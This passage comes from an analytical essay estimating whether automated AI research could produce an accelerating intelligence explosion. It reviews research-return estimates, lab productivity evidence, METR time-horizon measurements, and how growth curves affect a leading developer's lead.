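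Most of the gain in capability can come after growth stops accelerating. Suppose each generation of AI doubles capability, and generation times fall from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5 before reaching a minimum of one month. The first four generations take almost two years and improve AI 16-fold. The next 12, at one month each, improve it another 4,096-fold in a year.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate how much progress a software intelligence explosion would produce before it died down. They give about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They measure a year of progress by the recent pace, which came from chips and software together, so the explosion would have to exceed that pace through better software alone.

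## Estimates of the returns to AI research

A fully automated loop would accelerate if r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, were above 1. No such loop has ever run, so researchers estimate r from years in which people did nearly all the work. If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, Jones's equation implies that

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

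If AI becomes four times as efficient every year while laboratories double their research staff, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of staff, so r is 2. If staff had to quadruple every year to produce the same progress, r would be 1, and if staff had to grow 16-fold, r would be 0.5. The calculation has to use doublings (or logarithms) rather than percentages. Dividing the 300% gain in efficiency by the 100% gain in staff would wrongly give an r of 3.

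The method assumes that extra AI researchers would add to progress in the same way as extra human researchers have, and that growth is steady. When progress is speeding up, efficiency is still growing more slowly than the current growth in effort could eventually support, so the ratio understates r. This may matter now, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on it has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But these measures reflect extra chips as well as better software, so they don't show how much the ratio understates r.

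### Early estimates

The best early data come from chess. Whenever the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, add an improvement, they estimate how many Elo points it gains. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but does not rule out a value above it.

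Epoch also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software. For each, it had only an average rate of progress, which amounts to a single data point. The central estimates were all above 1, ranging from 1.1 to 3.5, but none was statistically significant, and Epoch gave more weight to chess. Some of the data also measured the wrong kind of efficiency. The image recognition figures, for example, measure the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the computing power each one uses once trained.

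In March 2025, Forethought raised these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4, because the originals left out many improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, and abilities that no earlier system had. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a rapidly growing supply of chips. They could run more experiments every year, and each increase in scale gave them new easy improvements to find.

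Davidson and Houlden put a number on each of these adjustments in August 2025:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---:|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the better abilities that more efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main stage of training | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in chips for experiments | 3 |
| Allow for no new, larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
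| Allow for returns to fall before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

The second row matters most, because without its adjustment the estimate would be 0.6, well below the threshold. The adjustment depends on how many extra copies of an AI would be as useful as a somewhat smarter one, and the evidence for this comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and conclude that there is about a 60% chance of progress accelerating after full automation. They treat every doubling of r within that range as equally likely, which gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1. In their model, r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits. With their central values, it drops below 1 after efficiency has improved about 70-fold, and progress slows from then on.

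Davidson and Houlden separately estimate how much faster research would become at the moment of full automation. If a developer replaced each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, the speed-up would be less than 900 times, because the AIs would duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. In a simple version of the model, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast and the faster thinking makes it 5.5 times as fast, or about 15 times as fast in total. Small surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

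### Why capability and efficiency both matter

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's October 2026 model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks.

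Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 900 more. If AI becomes able to do a larger share of the tasks but no more efficient, the chips have to divide their time among more tasks. The laboratory can never have more than the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the chips may do the work of 9,000 or 90,000 researchers, but the tasks that only people can do hold everything up. Progress keeps accelerating only if both conditions hold:

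efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the technology improves by 1%, each chip does η% more work on the tasks AI can do. The symbols μ, λ and β have the same meanings as before. The elasticity σ now measures how easily work on one research task can make up for a lack of work on another, and it is below 1 here.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns with the usual ratio. Efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and the number of staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

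Estimating the capability returns takes more steps, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks:

1. Since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, as METR measures it, has doubled every 131 days.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow.
3. In METR's collection of tasks, each doubling of the length that AI can handle removes about 60% of the remaining human work.
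4. Better software alone would therefore cut the human share by about 69% a year.

Tadepalli then compares this with the growth in research staff. With each doubling of cumulative effort, the limit that human tasks place on research would rise about 11-fold, which corresponds to capability returns of 3.45. Research would reach that limit only with enough AI labour to do all the other tasks.

To allow for uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs:

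| | Central estimate | 95% of simulations | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough for one but efficiency doesn't. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, much of which is weak.

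The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew fastest, and in none of the fifth where it grew slowest.

The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. Its figure of 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none of the tasks with measured times took more than 18.5 hours. If the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour, the capability returns fall to about 1.4. No direct estimate of σ exists for AI research, so Tadepalli uses one from a model of the whole economy. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike the work of choosing what to research. If such work is harder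 to automate than its length suggests, capability could be the bottleneck more often than in these simulations.

The model also leaves out the chips that laboratories need for experiments. If research effort included them, it would grow about 3.2-fold a year, and the efficiency returns would fall to 0.8. But if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as greater efficiency at one task, so it can't represent an explosion that depends mainly on superhuman judgement.

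### How strong the loop is today

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop while people still do part of the research. They multiply three numbers:

1. how much efficiency rises when research effort rises, which is r
2. how much AI capability rises when efficiency rises
3. how much research effort rises when AI capability rises

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They set r at 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency adds as much. To keep the loop going, a 4.5-point gain would then have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude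 Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The evidence so far suggests a smaller gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Even this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers speed up only part of the research.

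However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If the last eight of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Their calculation is therefore stronger evidence that the loop was too weak over the past two years than that it is too weak now.

The two papers use almost the same value for r, 1.07 and 1. They differ mainly in how they estimate what better AI adds to research. Tadepalli infers this from the lengths of tasks that AI can do and works out the long-run result, as the human share of the work shrinks towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports and test the loop at its recent strength. While people do most of the work, even a large improvement in AI adds little to total research effort, so the same loop could fail the test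 today and pass it later.

Both results depend on how fast efficiency is growing. If efficiency has risen 10-fold a year instead of threefold, and research effort has still tripled, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold falls from 15% to about 7% a point. The 9% they estimate would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

### How fast AI is becoming more efficient

A tenfold yearly gain is well within the range of published estimates. In February 2026, Epoch AI compared several of them, mostly for the main stage of training. The table adds three that Tadepalli uses or that come from the same experiments. Its last column gives r, assuming research effort grew 2.4-fold a year in every case.

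| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Range | Implied r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.3 |
| Training, from a statistical model of many tests | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.1 |
| Training, from models with similar scores | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 3.5 |
| Running open models at a fixed science score | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Old and new designs, extrapolated to large training runs | 2.2-fold | not given | 0.9 |
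| The same designs, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | not given | 0.1 |
| Epoch's best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.7 |

The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. A common method is to find models with similar scores and measure how quickly the computing power used to train them falls, but there may be few to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold. Statistical models can use more of the data, but they often assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false.

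Falling prices don't directly measure efficiency either. The 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye report would put r at about 3, but prices also fall because chips get cheaper and profit margins shrink. A developer can also spend more on training a model to make it cheaper to run. With a fixed stock of chips, none of this would help a loop accelerate. Tadepalli therefore uses a much lower figure for running costs, which excludes the effect of cheaper hardware.

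The missing data matter most for models released since 2024, for which Cunningham and colleagues describe the estimates of computing power as uncertain. If outsiders think a model needed three times as much computing power as it did, they underestimate its efficiency threefold. The same error in older models would leave the estimated growth rate unchanged, but if the error grew from nothing to threefold over two years, the true yearly gain would be 1.7 times the published one.

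### New ideas, better data and larger scale

A high rate of efficiency growth raises the estimate of r only if research effort produced that growth. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such a large gain, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

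Better data could explain part of the progress in AI. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add examples written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the computing power, but that figure leaves out the computing power used to train the larger model. Distillation helps developers reproduce existing abilities in smaller models, but it is less clear that it helps them reach new ones.

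Another explanation is that some algorithms work better in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If this trend continued to 10²³ operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Developers could therefore have gained a lot of measured efficiency each year by training larger transformers, without any new ideas.

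According to Tadepalli's summary of the same research, algorithms became about 6,900 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. If a fixed stock of chips allowed only those other gains, r would be about 0.1 and the loop would soon stall.

This is the strongest evidence against a high r, but it is extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs 100,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in data or in later stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because those were the runs they were planning. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories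 already do to some extent.

Figures from OpenAI show that a measure of the main training stage can miss much of a developer's progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Mowshowitz adds that scores from different developers are hard to compare, because each company divides text into pieces differently and uses different data.

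OpenAI's score then improved steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. At Anthropic, METR thinks AI probably caused most of a roughly twofold speed-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The causes of an acceleration can therefore differ greatly between companies, and a rising curve alone is not evidence that r is above 1.

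Epoch's February 2026 analysis concludes that faster efficiency growth makes an explosion more likely, while dependence on larger training runs makes it less likely. Its author considers the second effect somewhat stronger but does not rule out an explosion. On this evidence, a central estimate of r near 1 seems reasonable, with little reason to prefer 1.2 to 0.8. The balance could change if AI designs better practice tasks for its successors, because that loop might continue without ever-larger training runs.

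### Experiments that would narrow the range

Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with much larger training runs would test whether the transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale. Researchers could also combine old algorithms with new data, and new algorithms with old data, to measure how much algorithms and data each contribute. If most of the gain remained with the size of the training run held fixed, the higher estimates of r would be more believable.

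A laboratory could measure what extra labour adds without extra chips by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing how much they improve the same system. This would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. METR has run a similar test, in which the task was to speed up the training of a small language model. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour continued to bring gains. Repeating the test with each new generation of AI would show whether the agents' limit is rising.

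A developer could estimate how much each point of capability adds by randomly assigning successive models to its teams and measuring how much useful research each team completes. Engineers' estimates of their own speed can't replace this experiment, because they don't measure the laboratory's total output.

Some of the missing information can be gathered without experiments. Developers could publish the computing power used to train models since 2024, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Outsiders have no data on the share spent on running AI researchers. It may be changing quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that would be easiest to carry out is to ask research managers how much more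 progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

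## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

The case for a runaway leader depends on a growth rate that keeps rising, so a one-time speed-up from using AI would not be enough. Nearly all the direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from 2025 and 2026, when AI was only beginning to do much of the work.

The cleanest measurement comes from a small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and the researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast. The self-improvement loop would be very strong if every new model brought another gain of that size across all of AI research, but the experiment covers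 only one pair of models and one task with a clear score, the kind AI does best.

### What the laboratories report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality. Coding has sped up in at least two steps. Output per engineer was flat until 2025, rose when Claude became able to run code, and rose more steeply in 2026 when Claude could work alone for longer.

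Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of projects the researcher finishes, and so the amount of code. The eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that people now use far more code per project, or write code for jobs they would once have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

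The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is the median estimate from 130 people on its research teams, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected 2.5 by March 2027, a smaller percentage rise than in the year before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how badly people judge this. In an earlier randomised trial, AI tools had slowed experienced developers down, although METR (2026) has since reported that newer tools speed them up.

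OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives more detail on individual tasks. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents finished alone rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

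OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means 60% of a team with the agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In a separate question about giving up some of the team's computing power, the median answer was 30%.

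People still supply most of the ideas, but this may be starting to change. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the researchers on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited the agent with key insights. Researchers on later training stages credited people with every idea for both models.

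The effect on OpenAI's models is much smaller than the rise in AI use. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives figures for both. Agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, though the extra work agents have done since the summer may not have reached finished models yet.

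### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Progress in Anthropic's models has sped up more. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff, and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Because the index works like a logarithmic scale, a faster rise in scores means a higher percentage growth rate.

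The estimate depends on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does.

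METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR didn't think these could explain how long it has lasted. Outsiders can't properly check METR's assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

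In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI enables it to make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

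Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They may be exaggerating, but even a real 12-fold gain on some tasks could produce only a roughly twofold gain overall. By Amdahl's law, if half of the work goes 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole job goes 1.85 times as fast. Speeding up the first half 24-fold would raise that only to 1.92.

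METR saw no sign that chips, data or a lack of new ideas would stop further acceleration within a year, but it changed its mind about these limits several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz adds that including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. One would expect such a rise if the pace were still increasing, but it is small compared with the margin of error. The public evidence therefore supports one large increase in Anthropic's growth rate but leaves unclear whether the rate is still rising.

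### The length of task that AI can complete

METR's best-known measure of AI progress has also sped up. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains how it works:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
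4. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task, and it fails at about half of them.

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a rate at which the horizon grows about tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks in November 2026. These models usually matched or beat the people METR tested at coding and at optimisation, where the aim is to improve a number such as a program's speed.

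Anthropic's optimisation test shows a similar jump. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the original code was and don't imply that real training runs sped up by the same amount.

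Time horizon estimates are very noisy for the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR (2026) updated its method in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, and had estimated the rest. A horizon can also rise explosively simply because a model stops making mistakes. Given this uncertainty, the small difference between the doubling times reported by Anthropic in June (four months) and METR in November (3.6 months) can't show that growth is still accelerating.

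Tasks at work are also messier than tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that their agents complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about nine minutes for Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Forecasts based on test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap exists because METR's times come from people who are generally skilled but may be new to a project, while an expert who knows it well can be several times faster. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Google's trend is unknown because it has published data for only one period.

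### Causes other than self-improvement

The growth in time horizons sped up around 2024, before AI helped much with research. Even the technical workers in METR's survey estimated the gain from AI at only 1.3-fold in March 2025, so self-improvement can't have been the main cause of that acceleration.

A better explanation for the acceleration is that developers began training models to reason before answering, with much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which this training relies on. For a while, a developer can also increase reinforcement learning faster than its supply of chips. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of the computing used for training is a 50-fold increase with no new chips. The developer can't repeat that increase,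 so this source of acceleration should fade.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs also appears to explain much of Anthropic's later acceleration, though they couldn't tell how much was due to AI. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster. Both findings could be right if the extra money went on staff, data and experiments. Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals, as Naam points out, and a follower can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already found.

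It would take a lot of hiring to produce the same effect. In Jones's equation, a laboratory needs twice as many researchers as it would otherwise have had to double its growth rate with people alone, or about three times as many if duplicated work lowers λ to 0.6. METR had Anthropic's staff numbers and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The evidence for a working loop at Anthropic is therefore fairly good, even though self-improvement doesn't explain the industry's earlier acceleration. It is harder to tell whether each point of capability now adds the roughly 15% to research productivity that a self-sustaining loop needs.

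### Research without a clear score

The loop could keep strengthening if AI took over the work that people still do, such as choosing what to study and recognising when an idea has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills with "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from what it is meant to handle. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and some of the original authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

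The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, further credit for chips, and full web access. Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their first hypotheses were close to those of the human authors, but they abandoned these after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for at least 36 hours and settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer accepted none of their drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

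Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The group planned further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Other tests of newer models found weaknesses in open-ended work. In METR's November update, AI models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried the two models on tasks from its own work, neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

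Agents do far better on an open problem with a numerical score. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

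Claude's judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had different models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researcher did. It preferred those of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. When the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

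How much AI's poor judgement slows recursive self-improvement depends on what kind of work drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much work at the leading laboratories requires open-ended research. If very little does, AI could speed up research a great deal before its poor judgement became the bottleneck.

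### Twice as fast, or doubling with each generation

Suppose a laboratory makes two years' worth of progress, at its old pace, in one year. It may have worked twice as fast all year and may stay at that speed permanently. Or its speed may be doubling with each six-month generation of AI. In that case, it worked at 1.33 times its old pace in the first half of the year and 2.67 times in the second, which also averages 2.

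The two possibilities lead to very different amounts of progress, measured in years at the old pace:

| Time since the speed-up began | Twice as fast throughout | Speed doubles every six months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 18 months | 3 | 4.7 |
| 2 years | 4 | 10 |
| 3 years | 6 | 42 |

If AI capability used to double every year, three years at twice that pace would improve it 64-fold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would still be a straight line, but twice as steep. The laboratory whose speed keeps doubling would improve its AI about four trillion-fold in the same three years, so a shortage of chips or some other limit would almost certainly slow it down before then.

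METR's estimate that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one fits both columns. Comparing the two halves of that year could help tell them apart, because a laboratory whose speed doubles every six months makes twice as much progress in the second half as in the first. A second year of data would make the difference obvious, since a steady laboratory would make two more years' worth of progress and an accelerating one would make eight. Anthropic has more recent measurements than outsiders do, because it finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

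## How the growth curve changes the size of a lead

Suppose two developers follow the same curve, with the follower always six months behind and copying nothing. According to the fourth premise, a rising growth rate will turn this fixed time lead into a growing capability lead. The accelerating, exponential and decelerating curves worked out earlier (p = 1.2, 1 and 0.8) can be used to test this. On each curve, AI's efficiency A doubles in the first six months, so the leader's AI is twice as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts.

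If t is the number of months since a developer started, the accelerating curve is

A^(−0.2) = 1 − 0.02157 × t

The left side falls by 0.1294 every six months. It has reached 0.25 when the leader is 1,024 times as efficient as at the start, so

follower's A^(−0.2) = 0.25 + 0.1294 = 0.3794

follower's A = 0.3794^(−5) = 127

lead = 1,024 / 127 ≈ 8

On the decelerating curve, A^0.2 rises by 0.1487 every six months. After the same 1,024-fold gain, the leader's A^0.2 is 4 and the follower's is 3.851. The follower's efficiency is therefore 3.851⁵, or 847, and the lead has shrunk to a factor of 1.2. On the exponential curve, the lead is always a factor of two.

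| | p = 1.2 | p = 1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lead when the follower starts | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Lead when the leader has gained 32-fold | 3.2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Lead when the leader has gained 1,024-fold | 8 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Time the leader takes to gain 1,024-fold | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

The eightfold lead depends on AI improving continuously. If it improves in six-month generations instead, as in the stepwise version of the accelerating curve, the lead is only fourfold when the leader's AI has improved about 1,000-fold.

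The general rule follows from the fact that the follower is now where the leader was six months ago:

lead = A(t) / A(t − 6)

In other words, a six-month lead is worth exactly as much as the leader has improved in the past six months. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

growth rate of the lead = leader's growth rate now − leader's growth rate six months ago

A six-month lead gives the leader a growing capability advantage only if the growth rate rises, and the advantage stops growing once the rate has been steady for six months. For example, the time horizons METR measures now double about every 3.6 months instead of every seven. A developer six months ahead used to have a time horizon 1.8 times as long as its follower's, and now has one 3.2 times as long. That ratio will increase next year only if the doubling time falls again.

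So premise 4 holds under its own assumptions. Real developers may not share a curve, though, and the curve may not keep bending upward.

### Ceilings, spurts and followers with more chips

A ceiling on efficiency eventually wipes out the leader's advantage. Suppose the best possible AI is 1,024 times as efficient as the first, and growth on the accelerating curve slows as it nears that ceiling, as in the earlier formula. The leader's advantage peaks at about 4.4 times after 33 months, when the leader is at 30% of the ceiling and the follower at 7%. It falls back to two times by month 41 and 1.1 times by month 46, even though the follower is still six months behind.

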